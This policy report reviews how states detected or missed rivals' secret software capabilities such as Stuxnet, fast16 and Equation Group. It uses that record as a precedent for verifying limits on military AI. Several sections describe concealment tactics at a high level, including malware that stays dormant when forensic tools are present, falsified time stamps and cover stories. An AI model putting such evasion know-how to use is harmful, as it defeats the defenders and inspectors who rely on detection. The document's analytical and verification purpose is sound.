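# How states have found, or missed, rivals' secret software capabilities, and what this means for verifying limits on military AI

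## What counts as a secret software capability, and how to date its discovery

States have kept software secret from one another for about as long as they have used computers. Some of it breaks into foreign machines to copy or damage what is there, some reads encrypted messages, and some taps cables and radio links. Rivals found some of these capabilities within a few years and missed others for decades. Leaked files and the work of security companies now make it possible to estimate when many of these capabilities were created, first used, and noticed by others.

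Researchers have proposed agreements under which the leading AI powers, above all the United States and China, would limit or pause the most advanced AI development. Before signing, each party would want to know how long it would take to discover that a rival had secretly built a dangerous military AI system. The public record holds no comparable history of hidden AI projects, so the record on secret software is the nearest precedent. It is imperfect because training a leading AI model takes a building full of chips, whereas a spying program fits on a memory stick.

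How long discovery takes matters as much as whether it happens at all. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between a leading country and a follower six months behind. At the start, the follower would need 12 months of secret work to reach the leader's frozen level. Two years in, it would need less than six, because computing power has kept growing while research stood still. The scenario is illustrative, but it suggests that the leader would have a matter of months to discover the cheating and respond before the follower catches up. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) expects the search to be harder than past hunts for secret nuclear, chemical and biological programmes, because chips and data centres are the only ingredient with a notable physical footprint and AI research needs relatively few chips.

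### The terms

Most attacks on computers start from a vulnerability, a flaw in a program that lets an outsider do something its makers never intended. An exploit is the code, data or sequence of commands that takes advantage of the flaw. IEEE's *Exploit* describes the vulnerability as theoretical and the exploit as what turns it into an attack. A zero-day is a flaw unknown to those who could fix it, or an attack that uses such a flaw. The US government's glossary entry, NIST's *zero day attack*, covers flaws in hardware as well as software. Several intelligence services may know about the same zero-day while the manufacturer does not.

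Some definitions of a cyber weapon are broader than others. The political scientist Thomas Rid, as quoted in the National Security Archive's *cyber weapons*, limits the term to code used or designed to threaten or cause physical, functional or mental harm. A program that quietly copies a ministry's email would not qualify under this definition. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Governance of Dual-Use Technologies* has a broader definition, which covers any code meant to have specific negative effects on a target's systems or the information in them. Serious harm is also difficult to cause. Rid and McBurney (2012) argued in *Cyber-Weapons* that ready-made tools cause embarrassment and inconvenience, while truly destructive attacks need complex packages built for the purpose.

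Cryptanalysis means finding ways to read or forge protected messages without the key. NIST includes the search for mistakes in a cipher's implementation, which can be easier in practice than defeating the mathematics. Signals intelligence is intelligence gathered by intercepting communications and other electronic signals. The *Signals Intelligence (SIGINT) Overview* from NSA, the US signals intelligence agency, lists radars and weapons systems among the sources. The two are often used together because intercepted messages are often enciphered. They are also particularly hard to discover, because a state that records a rival's radio traffic and deciphers it at home leaves nothing on the rival's computers to examine.

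Dual-use items serve both civilian and military or intelligence purposes. European Union law counts software and technology among them, according to EUR-Lex's summary, *dual use export controls*. These items are hard to inspect because the two uses look much the same from outside. Engineers use the simulation program LS-DYNA for car crash tests, for example, but *fast16* (2026), from SentinelLABS, the research arm of a security company, notes that public reporting on Iran's suspected nuclear weapons work also cites the program. An inspector who found it on a university's computers would learn very little about what it was used for.

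This report uses the broad term "secret software capability" for a working program, cryptanalytic method or collection technique that a state can use and conceals from its rivals. The term excludes plans and unfinished projects. It covers spying tools, whether or not they count as weapons, and would also cover a trained AI model that an army kept secret.

### Five dates and four lags

Every secret software capability has up to five dates in its history. The table lists them with an invented example, in which State A writes a program to copy documents from State B's defence ministry.

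| Date | What happens | Invented case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| t0 | The capability exists | 2004: A finishes the program |
| t1 | First use | 2010: A installs it in B's ministry |
| t2 | Detection by the rival | 2012: B's technicians find it and tell nobody outside |
| t3 | Attribution | 2013: B establishes that A is behind it |
| t4 | Public knowledge | 2016: a security company publishes a report |

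The detection lag is the time until the rival learns of the capability, and one can count it from existence (t2 − t0) or from first use (t2 − t1). The disclosure lag is the time until the public learns of it, from either starting point (t4 − t0 or t4 − t1). For the invented program this gives four answers:

| Measure | Calculation | Years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Detection lag from first use | 2012 − 2010 | 2 |
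| Disclosure lag from first use | 2016 − 2010 | 6 |
| Detection lag from existence | 2012 − 2004 | 8 |
| Disclosure lag from existence | 2016 − 2004 | 12 |

The same program therefore stayed hidden for two years or for twelve, depending on what is being measured. The two-year figure measures how well B watches its own computers, and it is enough if an agreement forbids only use. If the agreement forbids possession, the relevant figure is eight years, which is how long A held an option that B did not know about. The detection lag from first use can also be negative. If an informant had told B about the program in 2007, B would have known three years before A installed it. When a weapon does its damage on the first day, detection is not much help unless it comes before first use.

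Published figures are seldom labelled this way. A RAND study of more than 200 zero-days found that they last 6.9 years on average, measured from the first private discovery to public disclosure, according to Defense Daily's *RAND study finds zero day software vulnerabilities lifespan almost seven years*. The figure is therefore a disclosure lag from existence, and does not measure how soon a rival service found the same flaws. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, RAND researcher Ablon's presentation of the work, lists whether others know of a flaw as a separate question from how long the public remains unaware of it.

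The dates are less certain than the calculated lags imply. The table has one early date for each cyber weapon, but a formal model in *Cyber Warfare* has three: when design starts, when the weapon is available, and when its harmful part can fire. Counting from the start of design gives a longer lag than counting from completion. A time stamp inside a program does not always settle t0 either. The operators of DarkUniverse, a spying tool described in Kaspersky's *DarkUniverse*, compiled a fresh copy for each victim just before sending it, and the last versions had nothing in common with the first. A stamp from 2017 would date only that copy and miss eight years of earlier work.

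Lags counted from first use tend to be too short, because investigators can date only the earliest use they know about, and the real first use may have been earlier.

Attribution, t3, comes in degrees. *Publicly attributing cyber attacks* (Egloff and Smeets, 2021) distinguishes knowing who was at the keyboard from knowing who bears responsibility. It reproduces Jason Healey's ten-step scale, which runs from a government that would help stop the attack to one that conducts it with its own forces and hired proxies together. Attribution also depends on how B discovers the program. An informant inside A's service would reveal the program and its owner on the same day. Technicians who find strange code on a server may know for years that somebody is spying on them without knowing who, and their government can hardly invoke a treaty until it can identify the party responsible.

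### Why the rival's own date is usually missing

B's silence in the invented case is ordinary. Egloff and Smeets describe three options for a government that has caught an intruder: tell the public, tell the intruder privately, or keep the knowledge within the government and perhaps a few partners. Going public shows the adversary what the government can see. The intruder may then change methods or go quiet, and the government loses a source. Lawfare's *Why Do Governments Reveal Cyber Intrusions?* adds a middle option, in which a state announces the attack but withholds the attacker's name to protect the sources that supplied it.

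As a result, t2 is often secret while t4 is public. A rival that has not already found the capability can learn of it from the public disclosure, so the disclosure lag gives an upper limit on the detection lag. In the invented case, an outsider who knew only the public dates could say that B took at most six years from first use to detect the capability. B actually took two, but the public dates would be the same if B had noticed nothing until the report came out.

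Public disclosure gives only the latest date by which a capability was discovered, and one leak suggests that a rival state may have found it years earlier. In 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools stolen from the NSA, including scripts that NSA operators ran on machines they had broken into to check for other states' hackers. The Intercept's *Leaked Files Show How the NSA Tracks Other Countries’ Hackers* (2018) reported that the agency was tracking at least 45 state operations by 2013, the year in which the files are thought to have been stolen. Hungarian researchers used the order of the scripts' numbered signatures to estimate when the NSA had added each one. One signature seems to match Dark Hotel, a group probably based in South Korea and active since about 2007. Kaspersky exposed the group in 2014, but the NSA may have been tracking some of its tools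 in 2011. Counted from first use, the disclosure lag would be about seven years and the NSA's detection lag about four.

DarkUniverse shows a wider gap. It was active from 2009 and corresponds to the 27th check in the same leaked script, so if the 2013 date for the theft is right, the NSA could recognise it within four years. Kaspersky's researchers found it only in 2018, with the leak to guide them. *ItaDuke*, an entry in Malpedia's reference catalogue of malware, dates their report to November 2019, ten years after DarkUniverse became active.

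Neither case quite measures what an agreement would need, because the NSA was a third party. The known victims of DarkUniverse were in Syria, Iran, Russia and half a dozen other countries, and there is no record of whether or when any of their governments noticed. Both cases also come from the minority that became known, which skews any average drawn from them.

### Knowing of a programme, a capability or a use

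"Detected" can mean at least three things. A rival may know that a programme exists, meaning an organisation with a budget and staff, what the programme's products can do, or where somebody is using them. A rival can know any one of these without knowing the others.

The United States is open about having cyber weapons. Its Marine Corps has a Joint Cyber Weapons program office, and RAND has published a study done for that office, *Quantifying Vulnerability Lifespans for U.S. Marine Corps Joint Cyber Weapons*, by Tierney, Wilson and colleagues. A foreign intelligence service can read about the program on a public website without learning which flaws the weapons exploit or whose computers they are in.

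The NSA's operators, by contrast, could establish that a tool was in use on a particular machine without learning what it did. Former officials told The Intercept that the operators had orders to run the scripts and report what they found, but nobody told them what the files were. They were told to pull back if they found one particular file, because it was unknown. One of the signatures matched Stuxnet, the program that sabotaged Iran's nuclear plant and that only a small circle in the US government knew about. One office of a state may know something that another doesn't, so "the date the rival learned" is less definite than it sounds.

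The program fast16 shows how far apart the three kinds of knowledge can be. Its core parts carry time stamps from the summer of 2005. It first checked for common security products and stopped if it found any. Otherwise it spread across the network by copying itself to machines with weak administrator passwords. On each machine it could load a driver that altered certain programs as the computer read them from disk. SentinelLABS found 101 rules for recognising and changing code, and a block of arithmetic instructions that rescaled numbers inside the victim's calculations. An engineer would have got results that were slightly and consistently wrong. Repeating the calculation on a neighbouring machine would not have helped, because that machine was probably infected too.

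The name became public in April 2017, almost twelve years after the driver's time stamp, in the same Shadow Brokers leak. It was on a list of drivers that NSA operators might encounter, with the remark "Nothing to see here – carry on". A copy of the program was already in VirusTotal, a public malware database, or was added soon after, and almost no antivirus product there flags it even now. SentinelLABS explained what the program was for only in 2026, nearly 21 years after the time stamp. The targets are still partly inferred. When the researchers ran the recognition rules against a large collection of software from the period, fewer than ten files matched two or more rules, and the best matches were three engineering and simulation packages, including LS-DYNA. Schneier on Security's *Fast16 Malware* (2026) calls the program "probably US in origin" and says that its owners deployed it against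 Iran.

The disclosure lag for fast16 is twelve years for its name and nearly 21 for its function, and the full list of targets is still undisclosed. The upper limit on the detection lag also depends on which of these facts is being dated. Anyone in Tehran who read the 2017 leak could have learned that something called fast16 existed, but not that it falsified calculations. It is not publicly known whether Iranian engineers had noticed wrong results years earlier and, if so, whom they blamed.

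Scher makes a similar distinction for AI. When the possible violator is a known company such as OpenAI or DeepSeek, everyone knows the programme exists, and inspectors need to learn what it is working on. When a state runs a project in its own secret data centre, inspectors may not know there is anything to inspect.

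## Why states hide software capabilities, and when they risk using them

Most secret software capabilities work only while the target doesn't know about them. If a manufacturer learns of a flaw in its program, it can issue a patch that corrects it, and the exploit stops working. Similarly, once a rival discovers that its cipher is being read, it changes the key or replaces the cipher, which can make years of mathematical work worthless.

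A government can show off a missile without making it easier to stop, but revealing a software capability can help a rival block it. *Swaggering in Cyberspace* (Neuman and Poznansky, 2016) points to the parades, air shows and test flights that governments use to advertise their weapons. A foreign officer who watches a mobile missile roll past learns that it exists and roughly how powerful it is, but nothing that would stop it from flying. By contrast, if a government threatens to hack a particular dam's controls and open the floodgates, the operator can disconnect the controls from the internet. But secrecy also limits deterrence, because a rival can't be deterred by a weapon it doesn't know about and may not believe a claim made without proof.

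Disclosure does not always destroy a capability at once. *Timing of cyber conflict* (Axelrod and Iliev, 2014) cites a study in which about 30% of published flaws still had no patch after a month, and many organisations are slow to install the patches that exist. But disclosure can also do more damage than the state intended, because several tools may rely on the same means of access. *What a U.S. Operation in Russia Shows About the Limits of Coercion* (Jensen, 2019) notes that America's rivals use similar hardware and software, so a technique revealed to Russia may also stop working against China, Iran and North Korea.

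### Which capabilities a state can afford to show

Green and Long (2019) argue in *Conceal or Reveal?* that states sometimes gain by revealing such capabilities, which scholars had mostly assumed states always hide. Whether a state gains depends largely on two features, which Long explained in a podcast from International Security (2021), the journal that published the article. The first is whether the capability is unique, because a state with several ways of doing the same thing can do without one of them. The second is how quickly the target could fix the weakness.

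| | Target can fix it quickly | Target would need years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The state's only means of doing this | Hide | Depends on the case |
| One of several means | Depends on the case | Show |

An earlier essay, *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017), gives an example from each extreme. According to East German intelligence sources, the United States developed a programme in the early 1980s called CANOPY WING, meant to disrupt Soviet military command, including control of nuclear forces. The Soviets could probably have fixed the weaknesses it exploited fairly easily, and Washington kept quiet. In 1983, after the Soviets shot down a Korean airliner, the Reagan administration released intercepts of Soviet air-defence radio to show that Moscow was lying. The intercepts were useful but hardly unique, and Green and Long suggest that the Soviet air-defence forces were too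 rigid to overhaul their communications.

Green and Long's main evidence is the American hunt for Soviet missile submarines. In the 1960s the United States could track these submarines, had few other ways of getting early warning of a major war, and expected the Soviets to build quieter boats if they found out, so it kept the capability secret. John Walker's spy ring in the US Navy then told the Soviets, who developed longer-range missiles and kept their submarines near home. By the 1980s the Americans had recovered some of the capability and had concluded that the Soviets would struggle to build quiet submarines whatever they knew. Chiefs of naval operations then discussed it in public testimony to Congress. A former official told Green and Long that the aim was to show Moscow that the challenge was too great to overcome.

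Long expects a state in a major war to use whatever capabilities it has. In a crisis, showing a capability may make the rival back down, but the rival can then fix the weakness and return to the dispute two years later. Peacetime competition offers the best opportunity, because a state can steer its rival's long-term spending and planning.

The submarine history is a good comparison because the same two rivals faced the same problem twice, and American policy changed with how hard the problem was to fix. But it is only one case, and its most important disclosure was Walker's, which nobody in Washington chose. Long said that he and Green never found a satisfactory way to account for a state's ability to keep its secrets. Software is also much faster to fix than submarines. Rebuilding a fleet takes many years, while a software fix may take a few lines of code, so most software belongs in the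 left-hand column of the table. For software, Green and Long's argument therefore mostly supports the older view that states hide what they have.

### A model of when to use it

Using a capability can expose it just as showing it can. Axelrod and Iliev's model covers a state that has a way into a rival's computers and must decide each year whether to use it or wait. It has five ingredients:

- Persistence, P, is the chance that the capability will still work next year if the state does not use it.
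- Stealth, S, is the chance that it will still work next year if the state does use it.
- The stakes are what the state would gain by using it this year. The state knows this year's stakes but only the odds for later years.
- The discount factor, w, reduces the value of later gains. At w = 0.9, a gain next year is worth 90% of the same gain now.
- The threshold, T, is the lowest stakes at which the state will act.

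Let q be the chance that a year's stakes reach the threshold, and G the average gain in the years when they do. The value of the capability, V, is then:

V = q(G + wSV) + (1 − q)wPV

In a year when the state acts, it collects G and has a chance S of keeping something worth V next year. In a year when it waits, it collects nothing and keeps the capability with chance P. Solving for V gives:

V = qG / [(1 − wP) + qw(P − S)]

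Suppose that a die roll sets the stakes each year, from 1 to 6, and that P = 0.8, S = 0.4 and w = 0.9. A state that acts on a three or higher will act in two years out of three and gain 4.5 on average when it does. The top of the fraction is 2/3 × 4.5 = 3. The bottom is 0.28 + 0.24 = 0.52, so the capability is worth 5.77. The other thresholds work out as follows:

| Lowest roll on which the state acts (T) | Chance of acting each year (q) | Average gain (G) | Value (V) |
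| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 3.5 | 5.47 |
| 2 | 5/6 | 4 | 5.75 |
| 3 | 2/3 | 4.5 | 5.77 |
| 4 | 1/2 | 5 | 5.43 |
| 5 | 1/3 | 5.5 | 4.58 |
| 6 | 1/6 | 6 | 2.94 |

Three is the best threshold, slightly better than two. A state that waits for a six does badly, because its capability will probably stop working before one comes.

A state benefits from both higher P and higher S, but higher P raises the threshold for using a capability, while higher S lowers it. Axelrod and Iliev first vary P while keeping S at half of P. When P is 0.4 or less, the state should act on any roll, since the capability is likely to vanish anyway. The best threshold is two at P = 0.6, three at 0.8 and four at 1. They then hold P at 0.8 and vary S. The best threshold is three while S is 0.4 or lower, two at 0.5, and one from 0.7 upwards, because a state that can use a capability without losing it has little reason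 to save it.

The stakes in international politics are also more uneven than the faces of a die, because a war matters far more than an ordinary year. Axelrod and Iliev model this by giving the six faces values of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32. Take a capability that will almost certainly remain usable if left alone (P = 0.98) but is certain to be lost on first use (S = 0). With ordinary die values, the state does best to use it on a roll of four or higher. With the doubling values, it should wait for a six, which comes up one year in six on average. There is about a 16% chance that no six comes up in ten years.

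Such a capability leaves no traces of use for most of its life, because t1 may come many years after t0. Technicians who search the rival's computers in the meantime will find nothing, however good they are. Axelrod and Iliev warn defenders not to judge their vulnerability by what they see in quiet times, because an attacker may be waiting for higher stakes. Quiet spying has high stealth, so we would expect states to do a lot of it and victims to find some of it, while sabotage tools are more worth saving. An inspector who extrapolated from the intrusions found so far would therefore underestimate the most dangerous part of a rival's arsenal.

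Jensen notes, however, that most attacks begin as espionage, because the attacker has to get into a network before it can damage anything. A state that wants to be able to act at short notice may have to break in years ahead, and the target can find that intrusion even if the attacker never uses the weapon.

For persistence, Axelrod and Iliev cite evidence that other people independently found only 3–5% of browser flaws within three years, which implies a P close to 1. A capability that needs several flaws at once is more fragile, and they assign low persistence to Stuxnet, which used four. At the browser rate, however, the chance that all four would survive a year is more than 90%. For stealth, they cite evidence that attacks using zero-days lasted an average of 312 days.

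Axelrod and Iliev's historical cases are weaker evidence, because they assign high or low values of P and S after the fact, without measuring them, and then check whether the timing fits. Iran's hasty attack on the oil company Saudi Aramco in 2012 fits because the stakes looked high to Tehran. Routine Chinese espionage fits if China expected its tools to expire soon or its victims not to notice. The fourth case, China's halt to rare-earth exports during a 2010 dispute with Japan, does not fit, because China gave up a lasting source of pressure to free one trawler captain. Axelrod and Iliev conclude that China acted too early. It would be hard for any case to count against the model when its parameters are this loose. The model is useful mainly for showing whether each factor favors waiting or acting. As they acknowledge, it also leaves out the rival's own choices.

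### Rationing and cover stories

Intelligence services try to raise both P and S. To raise P, they limit who knows about a capability. The Pentagon keeps its most sensitive projects in "special access programs", each open only to a short list of people. According to Green and Long, even participants in classified war games may hear only that some unnamed capability exists and will work, which one participant called "magic pixie dust". The United States also has a formal process for deciding which zero-days to keep. Healey and Daniel (2026), in *After the Flood*, recall that the NSA itself considered some flaws so dangerous that it wanted to tell the manufacturer.

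To protect S, services limit how they act on the information. Acting on a deciphered message can reveal that somebody has read it, and a rival whose ambushes all fail will start to wonder why. On the same podcast as Long, the retired US Army colonel E.J. Herold described an intelligence officer who knows there is a bomb on the road an ally's patrol is about to take, but whose warning might expose how the officer knows. Herold credits General Stanley McChrystal with shifting the rule in Afghanistan from "need to know" towards "need to share".

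A cover source lets a service act on secret information more often. Suppose the service learns from a deciphered message where a supply ship will be. Before attacking, it can send a plane over the ship, low enough for the crew to see, so that the ship's headquarters blames the plane for the attack. The Allies did this to protect their reading of German Enigma messages. A service can also credit its information to an agent who does not exist. In the model, a good cover source raises S and so lowers the threshold for use. It also has an effect that the model leaves out, which is to make detection harder, because a victim with a satisfactory explanation for its losses may stop looking for another.

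Secrecy can also make a weapon less reliable. Holmes (2020) points out in *Article Review 145* that a weapon may perform badly or fail if nobody has practised with it under realistic conditions. A state that wants to be sure its weapon works has to test it, and a test can leave traces.

### Do states gain by hinting?

Some analysts think states should be less secretive. Neuman and Poznansky suggest that a state could privately tell its rival about one zero-day while making a demand. The rival could patch that flaw but would infer that the state had others at least as good, and the sacrifice would show that the state was serious. Holmes prefers to reveal what a weapon can do but withhold the technical data. The United States apparently did this with stealth aircraft in the 1980s, letting the Soviets know that the technology worked while feeding them false details about how. In 1988 the CIA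 found no evidence of a Soviet system to counter it. Mahnken adds in *Selective Disclosure* that a rival with only a partial understanding may waste money on countermeasures.

The United States hinted at a software capability after its forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in a raid on 3 January 2026. President Trump said that "a certain expertise" had turned off the lights in Caracas, and the country's top general listed Cyber Command, the military's hacking organisation, among those that had helped. *Layered Ambiguity*, from the British defence research institute RUSI, notes that Cyber Command itself said nothing. Former officials told Axios that the blackout looked like a military cyber operation (*Maduro raid had telltale signs of a cyber-enabled blackout*, 2026). But Brumfield's *The Caracas operation suggests cyber was part of the plan* reports serious physical damage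 to at least three substations, and *Layered Ambiguity* mentions bombs designed to disable power grids. Outsiders still cannot tell how much of the blackout, if any, software caused, so the hint probably did the United States little harm and gave rivals little useful information.

There is little evidence that hinting at a capability changes a rival's behaviour. Neuman and Poznansky's proposal is hypothetical. When the *New York Times* reported in 2019 that the United States had planted code in Russia's power grid, partly as a warning against election interference, Jensen could not say whether the warning had worked. He also cites a study that found cyber attacks in Syria and Ukraine did not change how the combatants behaved. War on the Rocks' *Are We Asking Too Much of Cyber?* fairly replies that threats of every kind routinely fail. Still, a state with a strong reputation for cyber capability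 may gain little from saying more. Libicki argues in *Expectations of Cyber Deterrence* (2018) that American cyber reprisals are part of deterrence as long as other countries know the United States is capable of them.

States sometimes reveal that they have hackers and are willing to use them, but little else. According to RUSI, the United States first acknowledged an offensive cyber operation in 2016 and Britain did so in 2018, and both operations targeted the Islamic State group. Such statements, like the Marine Corps' openly named program office, confirm only that a programme exists.

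Even vague hints about a flaw have become riskier. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes a programmer whose AI agents found a flaw before the public patch, from only a rough idea of what it was about. AI is also likely to reduce persistence (P). Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) found that AI is already changing the pace at which people discover flaws, and Ofonagoro (2026), in *AI Could Shrink the Supply of Exploits Governments Rely On*, expects governments' stocks of exploits to shrink. Under Axelrod and Iliev's equation, a state should respond to lower persistence by acting at lower stakes. If P in the doubling-stakes example fell from 0.98 to 0.5, the best threshold would drop from six to four, and the state would act in one year in two instead of one in six.

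## Discovery by examining attacked computers

Once a state uses a secret program against a rival, a copy usually ends up on one of the rival's computers, where the rival's technicians can analyze it. This is the most direct way to discover a software capability. Discovery can still take years, partly because people often have a copy of the program long before they understand it.

### How an investigation works

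An investigation usually starts with an anomaly, such as a crash, an odd connection or a login from an unfamiliar phone. Technicians then recover a copy of the suspicious program, called a sample, and reverse engineer it, working out what it does from the finished code. They look for related samples in malware collections, estimate when the attackers built and used the program, and finally try to establish who was responsible.

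An attacked computer may show no anomaly. Hackers who broke into the American software company SolarWinds hid a program in its product. Check Point Research's *SUNBURST teardrop and the netsec new normal* describes the unusually thorough list of forensic tools that the program checked for. The program stayed inactive if it detected any of them running, a precaution similar to fast16's. Such programs therefore run mostly on computers that nobody is monitoring closely.

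Recovering a sample helps only if somebody recognises it. Malware called Irongate, which borrowed ideas from Stuxnet, reached a public scanning service about a year before researchers noticed it. According to Fortune (2016), two unidentified sources uploaded separate versions and neither triggered an alert. Irongate could not harm working industrial equipment, so the mistake did no damage. Other programs run only in a device's memory and disappear when it restarts, leaving no file to recover.

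Reverse engineering can show what a program does without showing why. Microsoft's *Project Ire autonomously identifies malware at scale* notes that many features of malware, including defences against reverse engineering, also appear in harmless software. AI is speeding up this work unevenly. For DAPLab's *SRE-Bench*, experts wrote 19 private programs, averaging 16,900 lines of code, and disguised them in various ways. The best of five AI models fully solved 31.5% of the resulting tests.

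Investigators can work out how an operation developed if companies share related samples, but not from a single sample. Stuxnet recorded the date and some system details each time it infected a computer. Mikko's *Stuxnet, Once Again* describes how the security company F-Secure gave its samples to a competitor, Symantec, which collected more than 3,000 samples from several firms and reconstructed how Stuxnet spread.

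Attack software is hard to date because attackers can falsify its time stamps. Most of those in the oldest known version of Stuxnet point to about 2001, but *Stuxnet 0.5*, by McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues, treats them as unreliable and relies instead on outside records, such as the registration of the internet addresses that the program contacted. The first use of an attack program is also hard to date, partly because victims delete old logs. In September 2025 Google described BRICKSTORM, a suspected Chinese spying campaign in which intruders stayed for an average of 393 days and, in many cases, the logs from the first break-in no longer existed.

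Attribution is usually the weakest step. Code may resemble an earlier tool because the same people wrote both, or because somebody copied the earlier one. Working hours and language settings are even easier to fake.

### fast16

Researchers had trouble with almost all of these steps when studying fast16, which corrupted the results of engineering software. The Hacker News (2026) dates fast16's driver to 19 July 2005 and its main program to 30 August. Other evidence is consistent with these dates. The program looks for a firewall made by Sygate, which Symantec bought that August, and Symantec had withdrawn Sygate's products by November. The driver also does not work on Windows 7 or later.

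The date of first use is less clear. SecurityWeek's *Pre-Stuxnet Sabotage Malware ‘Fast16’ Linked to US-Iran Cyber Tensions* reports an attack in 2005. But the journalist Kim Zetter writes in Zero Day's *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests* that nobody knows when the attackers released it. The program's appearance on the leaked NSA list suggests that somebody did release it, but doesn't give a reliable t1 to go with fast16's fairly good t0.

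Sources also disagree about when the sample reached VirusTotal. The Hacker News gives 8 October 2016, citing VirusTotal's record, while Zero Day gives October 2017. The earlier date is more likely, since in April 2026 SentinelLABS described the upload as nearly a decade old. Zetter suggests the uploader may have belonged to the Shadow Brokers, who were then threatening to publish stolen NSA tools. That also fits 2016 better, because the group released the file naming fast16 in April 2017. If an Iranian engineer uploaded the sample instead, Iran suspected something in 2016, but there is no evidence of this.

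If the 2016 date is correct, VirusTotal had the program six months before its name became public. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade of SentinelLABS noticed the name in the leak and found the sample in 2019. It looked like an ordinary Windows service, but it stood out because it contained a leftover file path with the name fast16 and an interpreter for Lua, a small programming language that several sophisticated spying tools also use.

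Guerrero-Saade and his colleague Vitaly Kamluk then tried for years to decipher the code. They eventually succeeded with the help of AI, according to Zetter, and published the result in April 2026. The sample had been public for about nine and a half years, and a leading specialist had known of it for about seven, before any outsider could say what it was for. SentinelLABS has since turned the investigation into a test of whether AI models can do it on their own.

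Even that explanation did not identify the target. Reversemode's *Inside Fast16's Physics Sabotage Engine*, an independent analysis published days later, showed how the sabotage routine altered numbers but could not identify which physical quantity they represented. It speculates that engineers would come to believe a material was stronger than it was.

*Fast16* (May 2026), by Symantec's Threat Hunter Team, confirmed that LS-DYNA and AUTODYN were among the programs targeted. The malware interfered with them only when they were simulating high explosives, and the evidence pointed to nuclear weapons research. The analysis required knowledge of bombs as much as of software, and specialists at the Institute for Science and International Security, a nuclear research group in Washington, helped with it.

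It is still unclear what the engineers saw. Zetter reports that the false figures would have made successful tests look like failures, but Symantec leaves open whether users saw false failures, false successes or just inconsistent results. David Albright, the institute's president, thinks reductions of 1–5% would not have looked unusual. Symantec thinks an expert might have noticed, because fast16 changed some values and left related ones alone.

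Some indirect evidence suggests that the victims did notice something wrong. Fast16 targets up to ten versions of the simulation software, and its developers seem to have added support for an older version after a newer one. One explanation is that the engineers saw strange results, blamed the newer version and went back to the older one, so the attackers added support for it. Symantec calls this evidence anecdotal. If this explanation is right, the victims noticed an anomaly but investigated the wrong cause. It is not known whether they ever found fast16.

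The suspected American origin is also an inference. The leaked list included an instruction for NSA operators to leave fast16 alone, which suggests that it belonged to the NSA or a friendly service. Zetter thinks it could have come from the United States, Israel or another ally. The code contains traces of old-fashioned Unix development tools, which SentinelLABS associates with government or military engineers, but many countries employ such people. Albright is fairly sure Iran was the target, given the timing and the focus on uranium, though he cannot exclude North Korea or Syria. American intelligence concluded in 2007 that Iran had stopped its weapons work in 2003, while Israeli and German intelligence believed it had resumed in 2005.

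I would therefore not count any of the early dates as detection. From 2016, anyone could download fast16, but a government that did so would have learned little it could act on. For the purposes of an agreement, a rival has detected a capability when it knows roughly what the capability does.

### Stuxnet

Stuxnet, which sabotaged the centrifuges enriching uranium at Iran's Natanz plant, also sat in a public collection for years before anyone recognised it. Its main dates are as follows:

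| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| November 2005 | The developers register internet addresses for its control servers |
| Autumn 2007 | A Dutch mole installs it in Iran |
| November 2007 | Somebody submits version 0.5 to a public scanning service |
| June 2009 | The first of the faster-spreading 1.x versions infects an organisation in Iran |
| 17 June 2010 | VirusBlokAda, a security company in Belarus, reports the worm |
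| 1 June 2012 | The *New York Times* attributes it to the United States and Israel |
| February 2013 | Symantec publishes its analysis of version 0.5 |

Stuxnet was disclosed a little under three years after its first use. ABC News' *Cyber Superweapon Stuxnet Even Older Than Thought* (2013) noted that researchers had dated its creation to 2009 until version 0.5 showed it was older. SentinelLABS describes fast16 as at least five years older than Stuxnet, but development of the two began at about the same time.

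Stuxnet became public because it spread too widely. Version 0.5 spread only through project files for Siemens control software and exploited no flaws in Windows. The 1.x versions also spread over networks and on USB drives. Symantec's *Stuxnet Dossier* reported about 100,000 infected computers by late September 2010, roughly 60% of them in Iran. According to Zetter, the worm was discovered after it reached machines outside Natanz and made them crash.

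The two generations are useful to compare because they had the same target and probably the same owners. The attackers apparently gave up stealth in the later one to reach more machines. Version 0.5 went unrecognised for more than five years after its submission to the scanning service, even though researchers had clues to its existence in the later code. The first 1.x version infected its first known victim on 23 June 2009, and VirusBlokAda's report came just under a year later.

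Symantec's products were flagging Stuxnet under the generic name "Trojan Horse" before the company gave it a specific label on 13 July 2010. Symantec presented a full analysis 11 weeks later, on 30 September. The analysis of fast16 took about seven years from the time Guerrero-Saade found it. The Stuxnet analysts had thousands of samples, an identifiable target, and the attention of the whole industry.

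Accounts differ on how Stuxnet escaped. According to the *New York Times* report reproduced in D'Ascanio (2015), *Obama Order Sped Up Wave of Cyberattacks Against Iran*, a programming error let the worm onto an engineer's computer at Natanz and from there onto the internet. Symantec traced 12,000 infections to ten initial ones at five organisations with a presence in Iran, and concluded that the worm spread from these organisations to their partners. Both accounts could be true, but the infections Symantec recorded can be explained without the engineer's computer.

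The date when Iran discovered the worm is unknown. Intercepts cited by the *Times* suggest that Iranian engineers were baffled when centrifuges failed in 2008, and one of the attack's architects said that the Americans expected the engineers to blame bad parts or incompetence. The worm also sent normal readings to the control room during the attack. In November 2010 the head of Iran's nuclear agency said that Westerners had sent a virus "one year and several months ago", which dates the attack to about mid-2009 but doesn't show when Iran discovered it.

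Forensic work did not settle who was responsible. The *Times* attributed the attacks two years after the worm became public, relying on participants in the programme. It also reported that President Obama let the attacks continue after the discovery, and that a new version soon disabled almost 1,000 centrifuges. This is harder to confirm, because the Institute for Science and International Security dated the loss of about 1,000 centrifuges to late 2009 or early 2010, and the three 1.x versions that Symantec recovered all predate June 2010.

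### Spying tools and dormant access

Equation Group is the name that Kaspersky, a Russian security company, gave in February 2015 to hackers who had been active since at least 2001, and perhaps since 1996. Its researchers found one of the group's tools on a computer in the Middle East that held malware from several states' hackers. They then searched for related malware and found a family of tools, including a worm that used two of Stuxnet's zero-days before Stuxnet did. Kaspersky did not name a country, but the Shadow Brokers' leak later tied the tools to the NSA. The disclosure lag, counted from 2001, was about 14 years.

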